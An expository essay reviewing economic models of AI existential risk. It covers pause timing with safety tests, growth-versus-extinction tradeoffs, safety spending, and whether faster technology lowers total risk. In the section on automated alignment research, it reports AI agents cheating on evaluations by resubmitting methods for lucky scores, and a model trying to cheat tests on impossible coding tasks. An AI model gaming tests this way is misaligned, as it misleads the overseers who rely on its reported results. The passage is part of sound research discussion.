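In the last version of the model, the planner no longer knows the risk exactly. The starting risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the planner considers all seven equally likely. Safety work lowers the true risk on the same schedule as before. Each time this work removes another 20% of the remaining risk, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

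Suppose the system exists today. The first test comes after about ten weeks, when each of the seven possible risks has fallen to 80% of its starting value. The 1% risk is then 0.8%, the 50% risk is 40%, and the 99% risk is 79.2%. The seven risks average 40%, so the planner gives the system a 60% chance of passing.

If it passes, Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each case, 1/7, by the chance of passing in that case, and divides by the overall chance of passing:

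- starting risk of 1%: (1/7 × 0.992)/0.6 ≈ 24%
- starting risk of 50%: (1/7 × 0.6)/0.6 ≈ 14%
- starting risk of 99%: (1/7 × 0.208)/0.6 ≈ 5%

Doing the same for the other four cases and averaging gives a current risk of about 24%. If the system fails instead, the average rises to about 64%.

The second test comes after about seven months. Two passes bring the average down to 13%, while two failures leave it at 56%. By the end of the fast stage, further safety work has reduced these figures to 11%, far below the launch level of 31%, and 46%, far above it. Any date fixed in advance would be wrong in one of these cases. The best plan is therefore a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible set of results.

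Bostrom finds the best policy by working backwards from the end in steps of about 18 days. At each step, he compares the value of launching with the value of waiting. In the scenario above, the average wait is 1.4 years if the true starting risk is 1%, and 8.9 years if it is 99%.

Testing raises expected utility by between 0.06% and 3.6%, depending on the scenario. When the system exists today and the medium rate is 5%, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to 5.05 and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. When the medium rate is 10%, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. The planner is still about 3% better off, because the gain from launching two years sooner outweighs the extra risk.

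These gains are rough. The seven equally likely risk levels average 50%, so a planner without tests should pause exactly as long as one who knows that the risk is 50%. For the first of these two scenarios, Bostrom's earlier table gives a pause of 1.3 years, not 3.9, so the two sets of results are not quite consistent.

Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to the tests being infrequent and imprecise. There are only four in a little over six years, and a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time, while one with a 20% risk passes 80%. He adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

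### Will there be a burst of safety progress?

Bostrom gives reasons for expecting a burst but no data. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) has since provided some. In the study, AI agents did alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in teams of five. Each team tried to fix one of ten known failures, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear, in a small open model. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, checked its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

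The agents' leading methods reduced all ten failures, including on benchmarks that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea for a failure after 6.4 hours. This comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the humans, and starting from a human idea didn't improve their results.

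Another experiment in the same study closely resembles the first days of Bostrom's pause. Chen and colleagues took an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training, and had a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, try to fix it. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and brought the early version's score on an automated behavior audit to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%.

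This is good evidence that safety work can go very quickly when a real system is available and its failures are easy to measure, but weaker evidence for a burst of safety progress that starts when AGI arrives. The study doesn't compare stronger and weaker AI researchers, so it can't show how productivity changes as models improve. These agents also exist already, in what Bostrom would call Phase 1. If AI speeds up safety research gradually on the way to AGI, Phase 1 is more valuable than he assumes, and there is less reason to hurry through it.

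Chen and colleagues warn that progress may slow. Some failures may appear only when a system works on a task for days, so each experiment would take much longer, and agents have no score to improve when a failure has no benchmark. They also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they report came from cheating, but they note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

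Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automation could make safety research harder to check, even if the AIs doing it have no hidden goals. They are concerned about tasks that lack a clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a good score on an honesty test implies about a much more capable system. Training these AIs to win human approval will tend to remove the mistakes that people notice and leave the ones they miss. Stronger models also produce more complicated work, and may eventually rely on arguments that no human can follow. In other sciences, later experiments usually expose such errors, but errors in safety research might come to light only after a catastrophic launch.

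They also worry that researchers may count many studies as independent when the same AI model produced them all and they share its blind spots. With Bostrom's tests, for example, the average risk after two passes is 13% if the tests are independent, but 19% if the second test would always give the same result as the first and so adds no information.

Bowkis and colleagues argue their case without measuring how often such errors occur, but they cite signs of problems in current models. On impossible coding tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time.

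The two papers are compatible because they deal with different kinds of problems. A burst looks likely for failures that a benchmark can detect. I find no comparable evidence of a burst in judging whether a superintelligent system is safe to launch, and there the objection from Bowkis and colleagues is strong.

If there is no burst and the risk falls by 5% a year throughout, a planner who has the system today and faces a starting risk of 50% should wait about nine years. If the burst only appears to happen, the planner launches after 1.3 years, believing the risk is 26% when it is really 47%.

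### Who would pause?

Bostrom summarizes his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to slow down before full deployment. He adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Development might move to less careful countries or into military programs. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast once it ends.

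One commenter on Bostrom's paper replied that several of these describe a pause that fails. That is true, but people who campaign for a pause can't be sure that the one they get will succeed.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause until it has used up its lead over its rivals. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, which might cover the very fast stage, when the risk falls from 50% to 35%, but not the full 1.3 years. Rivals or governments would have to agree to a longer pause. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centers are idle.

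Jan Kulveit predicted in the same discussion that people would use the harbor phrase to support a vague sense that acceleration is good. Häggström fears that the paper will encourage Dario Amodei to press ahead. The worry is reasonable, because competition already pushes developers to hurry, and to pause they would have to resist that pressure just when the system is ready to sell.

Hurrying without pausing is worse than waiting in the five-year example, even with Bostrom's own death rate and utility function. Getting the system now and launching at once gives about 15% less expected utility than letting it arrive in five years and launching then. If the 1.3-year pause is equally likely to happen whether the system arrives now or in five years, hurrying is better only when the chance of the pause is above about 78%.

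## Accepting risk for economic growth and paying to reduce it

Bostrom's planner accepts a one-time risk at launch, mostly to gain longer lives. The planner in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in 2024) accepts a risk of human extinction that lasts as long as the AI runs, in return for economic growth. In a later paper, Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend on making it safer.

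### How long to run a risky AI

While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and humanity faces a yearly extinction risk δ. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever. The planner picks the T that maximizes

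e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where u(c) is the utility of a year with consumption c, and being dead has a utility of zero.

Running the AI for one more year brings a chance δ of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by gc, and each extra unit of consumption is worth u′(c). The planner should stop when δu(c) = gcu′(c). Dividing both sides by cu′(c) gives the stopping rule

g = δ × v(c), where v(c) = u(c)/(cu′(c)).

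Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets it at 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year. The planner stops when the growth rate equals the yearly risk times v(c).

Suppose utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Then v(c) starts at 6 and rises by the logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the planner stops when v(c) reaches 10. For v(c) to rise by 4, consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

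What the planner gets in return is surprisingly small. Expected utility rises from 6 to 0.67 × 10 = 6.7, a gain of 12%.

If the yearly risk is 2%, it is best not to run the AI at all, because a year of growth is worth 10% of a year's consumption and the risk is equivalent to losing 2% × 6 = 12%. The AI is worth starting only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%. Experts' estimates of the danger differ by far more than the gap between 1% and 2%, and Jones says both figures are made up.

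The logarithmic case also implies that making AI safer raises the overall chance of extinction, because the planner runs the AI for longer. Jones does not discuss this result. The best running time is 1/δ − 6/g, so the cumulative hazard is 1 − 6δ/g, which rises as the yearly risk δ falls. If engineers halved the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, the planner would run the AI for 140 years instead of 40, and the chance of extinction would rise from 33% to 50%. The planner's expected utility would still be much higher than before.

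Counting future generations greatly delays the launch in the timing models, but it does not change the result in Jones's simple model. Future people would lose their lives in a catastrophe, but they would also enjoy the higher consumption if it were avoided, so the size of the population and the discount rate both cancel out.

### When extra consumption loses value quickly

Logarithmic utility corresponds to a risk aversion coefficient γ of 1. At higher values of γ, extra consumption loses value faster as consumption grows. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, the utility function is u(c) = 7 − 1/c, where the constant 7 makes a year of life today worth 6 years of consumption. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is then 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%, so the planner stops after 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction. With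 γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with a 2% chance of extinction.

Rich and poor people would choose differently even if they shared this utility function. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average would want to run the AI for about 11 years. Someone who consumes twice the average would never start it, because they already value a year of life at 13 years of consumption.

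The formula 7 − 1/c also means that even infinite consumption would raise utility only from today's 6 to 7. Jones uses this to study a singularity, in which AI makes consumption infinite at once. Society either adopts the AI permanently, with a single risk of extinction at the start, or does without it. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/7, or 14%. But Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year without the AI. Under his discounting, that growth would provide half of the gain, so the highest acceptable risk is only 7%.

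| Risk aversion coefficient | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones prefers coefficients above 1, partly because he finds it unappealing that at 1 or below the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. But in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, pointed out evidence for lower coefficients. Studies find that when incomes rise by 1%, the value that people put on their lives rises by 0.5% to 1%. In Jones's framework, this implies a coefficient of 0.3 to 0.8.

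A coefficient of 0.5 would overturn the cautious result. The value of life in years of consumption then falls from 6 towards 2 as people get richer, and the planner never switches the AI off, even at a yearly risk of 2%, so extinction is eventually certain. But Lashkari's evidence comes from the range of incomes people have today, which is far below consumption 55 times as high. Nobody seems to know the right coefficient for such large gains, and the answer depends on it more than on anything else in the model.

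### Longer lives from AI

The last column of the table shows the acceptable risk if AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%.

Most of this comes from the extra years alone. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year on top of the death rate, so when the death rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the total rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. A constant yearly utility is then worth a third more, and a 25% risk of extinction exactly cancels that gain. Jones says lower mortality and extinction are "in the same units": people who tire of extra consumption can still want extra years. The value of extra years also produced the 97% threshold in Bostrom's now-or-never model.

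The contrast is sharper when Jones lowers the discount rate from 1% to −0.45%, which gives later generations much more weight. For a singularity without medical progress, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls from 7% to 3%, because the future that could be lost counts for more. If the death rate also halves, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. I would not put much weight on the 91%, because it assumes that the birth rate stays constant while the death rate falls, so the population grows faster forever. In another example, Jones fixes the number of births and doubles everyone's lifespan, which at most doubles the population, and the acceptable risk is 50%.

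### Growth without AI, and pausing for safety

In Jones's simple model, growth stops when the AI does. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, lets the economy grow by 2% a year without AI, and spreads the risk and the growth over time. This weakens the case for AI in two ways: AI adds only the difference between the two growth rates, and extinction also destroys the growth that would have happened anyway. If g₀ is the ordinary growth rate and ρ the discount rate, the stopping rule for logarithmic utility becomes

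g − g₀ = δ × (v(c) + g₀/ρ).

With a discount rate of 5%, the planner in the worked example stops after 16 years instead of 40. Houlden uses a coefficient of 1.01 and finds that the stopping time drops from 37 years to 15. With a coefficient of 2 and a 5% discount rate, the planner should not run the AI at all. Ordinary growth matters less if AI brings 30% growth.

Houlden also adds safety progress to the model. In one exercise, AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, and a six-month pause beforehand lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helps only if extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. The largest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future, while some losses are around 0.4%. A planner with a high risk aversion coefficient gains little because they would run the AI for only a few years anyway.

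When the planner can choose the length of the pause, and each year of pausing cuts the yearly risk by 10%, the best pause is 5 years in one case and 13 in another. The 13-year pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.27%, and the planner then runs the AI for a very long time. Houlden first found that not pausing was best in many other cases, but reported in August 2025 that the code had mistakenly stopped at the best nearby option instead of searching the whole range. The new code finds worthwhile pauses in cases where the original table had none, so the early results understate the value of pausing.

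### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, turns to the safety budget. Let s be the share of GDP that goes to reducing the risk, c the consumption that remains, p(s) the probability of extinction and V the present value of the rest of people's lives. The planner maximizes u(c) + (1 − p(s))V. The first-order condition is

u′(c) = −p′(s) × V.

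The planner keeps spending to reduce risk until the utility lost by consuming one dollar less equals the utility gained from the expected years of life that dollar adds.

In the baseline, extinction has a probability of 1% and would happen ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, lowering it to 0.75%. Nobody has measured either number. Jones values an American life at $10 million, a standard figure in US safety regulation, and uses a risk aversion coefficient of 2. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

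In Jones's model, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, the best amount would be 5.9%. If the planner also counted one future generation as large as today's population, it would be 29.5%. Across ten million random draws of the uncertain parameters, with the risk between 0% and 2%, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP. It is zero in a third of the draws, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it.

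These answers look much too high on Jones's own numbers. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per American, but it removes a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The discrepancy seems to arise because the formula uses ten years of spending to calculate the reduction in risk, but only one year of lost consumption to calculate the cost.

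Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The following table keeps all the other baseline assumptions.

| Extinction risk without spending | Best yearly spending by Jones's formula | With all ten years of cost included |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | none |
| 1% | 15.8% | none |
| 2% | 23.2% | none |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With the full cost included, spending out of self-interest is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. Above that, the best amount to spend rises quickly. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Anyone who accepts those estimates and Jones's guess about effectiveness should still want to spend 8% to 16% of GDP. Lashkari warns that the wording of such surveys can bias the answers, and quotes critics who think this one leans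 towards alarm. At a 1% risk, spending is worthwhile only for those with some concern for future people. If they count one future generation, the best amount is 2.7% of GDP.

The abstract of the published chapter repeats that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified in most of the cases considered, without placing any weight on future generations. Jones also compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He admits there is little reason to think this was the right amount.

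Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even without special concern for the far future. A simpler calculation supports that conclusion without relying on Jones's formula. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of US GDP, is straightforward to justify. Over ten years, this costs each American about $2,900. At the baseline value of life, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,300.

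It is hard to know whether the spending would reduce the risk. In a discussion of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys. The commenter also noted that many people in the field accuse one another of making the danger worse, and worried about what a sudden $100 billion a year would do. This is a good objection to any very large budget that has to start at once, but a weaker one to spending more than today, because present budgets are so small. The newspaper DT Next put current spending at 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified. If that refers to 1% of US GDP, about $300 billion, current spending is roughly $90 million a year.

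Lashkari questions whether a safety budget is a separate choice from the speed of development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how companies develop AI. He estimates that all AI investment was about 1% of US GDP in 2025. Jones's baseline safety budget would have been sixteen times as large.

### Why the tolerable risks differ so much

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026, first released in 2025) reach far more cautious conclusions. They compare a world without transformative AI, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with one where AI takes over the main decisions and annual growth reaches as much as 40%. Human extinction can follow immediately if the AI's goals conflict with human welfare, or later if its goals drift and people can no longer correct them.

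The paper's main case assumes 30% growth, a 3% discount rate and a risk aversion coefficient of 1.5. In this case, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (One passage gives 0.0028% because it misconverts the probability 0.0028.) The planner accepts AI that is certain to cause extinction only if the extinction is at least 196 years away. If the yearly danger keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never accepts AI.

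Jones's planner accepts risks of several percent even with a higher coefficient, mainly because the two models value life differently. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a consumption of 1, which they call the minimum for survival. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would mean a person could survive on about a dollar a year. With a coefficient of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model.

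The table below recalculates the tolerable immediate risk with Jones's value of life and everything else unchanged.

| Risk aversion coefficient | Growiec and Prettner | With a year of life worth 6 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

The tiny tolerable risks therefore require both a realistic degree of risk aversion and a value of life about seventy times the usual one, although the paper suggests that the risk aversion is enough. Someone could defend a value that high for extinction, on the grounds that it ends more than the lives of the people who die in it, but that would need a separate argument.

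Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay for complete safety. With logarithmic utility, the planner would give up as much as 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The 30% annual growth makes this less extreme than it sounds. Consumption would start at an eighth of today's level, return to today's level after seven years, and remain seven years behind where it would otherwise have been. The sacrifice would still be severe at first, but consumption would eventually far exceed today's level.

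They conclude that underinvestment is "colossal", based on figures like this and on estimates that the world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020. Spending is probably too low. But when money buys only a little safety, a government can't work out how much to spend from the most that people would pay for perfect safety. It needs to ask Jones's question about the effect of the next dollar.

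### Can private choices put a price on extinction?

The $10 million value per life reflects what people and governments pay to avoid small risks to individuals. Jones applies it to the risk of everyone dying at once. Like Bostrom, he therefore treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that counting extinction as worse could lower the acceptable risks.

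*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives one reason to treat extinction risk differently from an individual's risk of death. Having children partly makes up for the risk of one's own death, but nothing makes up for human extinction. A person's willingness to take a dangerous job may therefore be a poor guide to the risks humanity should take.

Actual government spending suggests the opposite. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) looks at US spending on asteroid defense, which also protects against a threat to whole populations. She roughly estimates that about $3 billion has reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population within ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. This implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses for lives ten years from now. Voters may care less about extinction than the models assume, or they may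 be bad at judging very small probabilities. Chevalier also points out that each country can leave the expense to others, since a safer AI or a deflected asteroid protects everyone. Low spending is therefore weak evidence that people think extinction matters little.

Lashkari suggests that planners might also dislike not knowing the odds. If the yearly risk in Jones's logarithmic example is equally likely to be 1% or 2%, a planner who maximizes expected utility runs the AI for about 7.5 years, while one who plans for the worse case of 2% never starts it.

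Growiec and Prettner worry that the choice may fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest that they mind risk much less than most people do. In Jones's example with a 1% yearly risk, a leader with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 would run the AI for 40 years, while a public with a coefficient of 2 would want to stop after 4.5 years. Under the public's utility function, running the AI for 40 years is about 22% worse than having no AI.

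## Whether slower progress lowers total risk

Slowing technology also means living longer with existing dangers, such as nuclear weapons. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) ask whether slower progress still makes humanity safer. They study the speed of technology as a whole, with AI as one example. They define a catastrophe as a human-caused event that results in human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare.

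The argument has changed between versions. In the first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), Aschenbrenner warned that even a short stagnation could greatly reduce humanity's long-run prospects. The 2024 version argued that concern for survival should typically favor faster development. In the newest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

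### Time spent at each level of technology

Suppose first that all risk is state risk, so the hazard rate δ depends only on the technology level A. One can find the cumulative hazard by adding up the hazard rate year by year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add it up over technology levels instead:

cumulative hazard = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA.

Here Ȧ is the yearly increase in technology, so 1/Ȧ is the number of years each unit of progress takes. Each level of technology contributes its hazard rate times the time society spends there. As long as technology keeps advancing, society passes through every level once, and speed changes only how long it stays at each.

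Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year for the next 20 years, then 1% a year for 40 years, and then zero, because technology has by then removed the danger. The cumulative hazard is 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.42, which implies a 34% chance of catastrophe. If everything happens twice as fast, the dangerous period starts after 10 years and lasts 20. The cumulative hazard halves to 0.21, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 19%.

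People living through the acceleration might well think it a mistake, because it raises the chance of catastrophe within the first 20 years from 2% to about 10%. Cumulative risk stays lower on the slower path until year 39.

The argument holds only if the hazard rate eventually falls toward zero. If it stays above some positive minimum, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that, with pure state risk, acceleration cannot make permanent survival less likely. Either the hazard rate falls fast enough for survival to be possible, and acceleration helps, or survival is impossible at any speed. Permanent stagnation rules out survival in both cases because it fixes the hazard rate at a positive level forever.

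But permanent survival is an odd thing to maximize if it may be impossible. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last 1,000 years, and at 1% only 100. If the dangerous period in the example never ended, staying at today's level of technology would be far better for everyone who would live in the additional centuries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilization's life expectancy in such cases.

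The philosopher Toby Ord raises a related problem in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). If humanity will die out soon after inventing some very destructive technology, moving all progress forward by a year also moves extinction forward by a year. Humanity loses a year at today's quality of life, and the rest of its future is unchanged. If humanity instead ends on a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, moving progress forward replaces a year at today's quality with an extra year at the final quality, which could be much higher. Ord doesn't try to settle which kind of ending is more likely.

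The sum over levels also implies that, with pure state risk, a pause lowers total risk only if progress catches up afterwards. Suppose progress stops for ten years just before the dangerous period begins. If it then resumes at the old speed, the pause adds ten years at 0.1%, and the cumulative hazard rises from 0.42 to 0.43. If it instead jumps straight to where it would have been without the pause, ten years at 0.1% replace ten years at 1%, and the cumulative hazard falls to 0.33. People who oppose pauses often warn about rapid catching up, but this is a reason against a pause only if the jump itself is dangerous.

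### Experiments that may go wrong

A commenter on the 2019 draft compared the problem to deciding whether to walk or run through the rain. State risk is like falling rain, in which running keeps a person drier. Step risk is like drops hanging motionless in the air, because the person would hit the same number at any speed.

Suppose progress requires 20 experiments, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, whether the experiments take ten years or a hundred. Stopping for good after the tenth lowers it to 18%. Delaying the experiments lowers the risk only if it gives people time to make them safer. Gan points out that a pause in AI development stops step risk only while the pause lasts, and that the state risk from existing models continues during it.

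Experiments may also be more or less dangerous when many happen at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly step hazard be proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of progress. If progress speeds up by a factor of m, the yearly hazard rises by a factor of m^ζ and the time needed for the same progress falls by a factor of m, so the cumulative hazard changes by a factor of m^(ζ−1). Doubling the speed leaves the cumulative hazard unchanged if ζ is 1, raises it by 41% if ζ is 1.5, and doubles it if ζ is 2. An exponent above 1 seems plausible if, for example, the same few inspectors have to watch twice as many experiments.

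### The speed with the least total risk

Most technologies probably bring both kinds of risk. Let s be the speed of progress relative to today's, a the yearly state hazard, and b the yearly step hazard at today's speed. A dangerous range of technology that would take L years to cross at today's speed takes L/s years, so its cumulative hazard is

L × (a/s + b × s^(ζ−1)).

At very low speeds a/s becomes huge, because society hardly ever leaves the dangerous range. If ζ is above 1, the step hazard becomes huge at very high speeds. The total is lowest in between, at

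s* = [a/((ζ − 1)b)]^(1/ζ).

With ζ = 2, this is the square root of a/b. The table below gives the chance of catastrophe for a range that takes 50 years to cross at today's speed, assuming humanity is safe afterwards.

| Speed | State hazard 0.4%, step hazard 0.1% | State hazard 0.1%, step hazard 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of today's | 56% | 22% |
| Half of today's | 35% | 18% |
| Today's | 22% | 22% |
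| Twice today's | 18% | 35% |
| Four times today's | 22% | 56% |

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article in a business newsletter, quotes the newest version of the paper as finding that the risk-minimizing growth rate "remains positive" as long as there is any state risk. 2PM infers that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely. That doesn't follow, because the best speed is positive in both columns but is half of today's where step risk is the larger danger.

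The amount of state risk therefore matters a lot. In the discussion of the first draft, Trammell supposed for illustration that the current hazard is 1% per century, and guessed that most of it comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles. If "most" means 80%, freezing technology would lower the hazard only to 0.8% per century. Catastrophe would still be certain eventually, but it would take about 8,600 years to become more likely than not. On those figures, permanent stagnation would be a very bad policy, but an extra 30 years at today's level of technology would add only about a quarter of a percentage point of risk.

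### Richer societies buy more safety

So far nobody in the model has reacted to the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who, unlike Jones's, can give up some consumption each year to reduce the hazard. Technology A sets the highest possible consumption, and the planner chooses the share x that people actually consume. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant. With α above zero, better technology is more dangerous if x stays the same. With β above α, society can lower the hazard by holding consumption constant and devoting all further growth to safety.

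Giving up 1% of consumption C costs utility in proportion to C^(1−γ), where γ is the risk aversion coefficient. It also lowers the hazard by about β%, which is worth more when the hazard δ or the value of the future, V, is higher. In a poor society the cost exceeds the benefit, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. If γ is above 1, richer people lose less utility from giving up 1% of their consumption, and they also have a better future to protect. At some point safety becomes worth buying, and from then on the planner keeps the cost equal to the benefit:

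C^(1−γ) = β × δ × V.

The value of the future eventually levels off, so the hazard must fall as consumption grows. With γ at 1.5, quadrupling consumption halves the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with economic models in which pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer. Faster growth helps by bringing the safer period forward and by giving the planner a reason to spend more on safety today, because the expected future is better.

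In their simulation, with a γ of 1.5 and 2% growth, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today, rises to just under 0.2% over about 25 years, and then declines. Humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology removes the risk of the next ten years, but raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

By their formulas, the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Meanwhile, the share of potential consumption that people enjoy falls by 1.2% a year and halves every 58 years. People still get richer, because potential consumption grows faster than that share falls, but after a few centuries nearly everything the economy could produce goes to safety.

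A chance of avoiding catastrophe forever also requires the coefficient γ to be above 1. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls too slowly for its sum over time to stay finite, and if γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a positive level. If Lashkari's evidence that γ is below 1 is right, catastrophe is eventually certain in this model.

Even when simultaneous experiments add danger, faster progress can lower the cumulative hazard if a planner responds by spending more on safety. If the exponent ζ is 2 and the other parameters produce the same path as in the simulation, briefly doubling the speed without a planner would double the cumulative hazard over the levels it covers. But a planner who is already spending on safety would respond to the higher hazard by spending more, and the cumulative hazard would fall by about a third. This assumes that the same spending protects against every experiment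 under way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is reasonable for monitoring wastewater to detect pandemics, but not for safety equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself.

Carl Shulman made the most damaging objection in a comment on the 2019 draft, which another reader reposted. He wrote that treating safety policy as one worldwide decision is "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A single worldwide planner would have no nuclear arsenals and would have prepared properly for Covid-19. Real governments and companies bear only part of the harm they risk, and even rich ones may build dangerous technology because they fear falling behind a rival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or overturn the benefit of growth, but think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. Competition between AI developers may well be a failure of that kind.

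The philosopher David Thorstad also criticized the model. According to a summary of his existential risk paper, *High risk, low reward*, he objected that an early version ties danger to consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. The 2024 version ties the hazard directly to technology, which largely meets this objection.

The curve is also hard to apply to AI because, in the simulation, wealth takes centuries to lower the risk. One defender of the first draft conceded that if advanced AI determines humanity's fate within 50 to 100 years, humanity will never get the long-run benefits of growth.

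### When safety improves on a fixed calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a counterexample to their argument. The hazard rate is still technology multiplied by a safety factor, but the safety factor is 1/(1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now. This factor represents policies and tools that improve with time, regardless of how advanced technology is. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k−2). For k below 1, the cumulative hazard over all future years is 1/(1 − k).

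| Growth exponent k | Cumulative hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no growth) | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 or more | Infinite | 0 |

Here faster progress always increases risk because it brings dangerous technology forward to years when protection is still weak, so stagnation is the safest choice. Speeding up progress from an exponent of 0.5 to anything above 1 reduces the chance of survival to zero.

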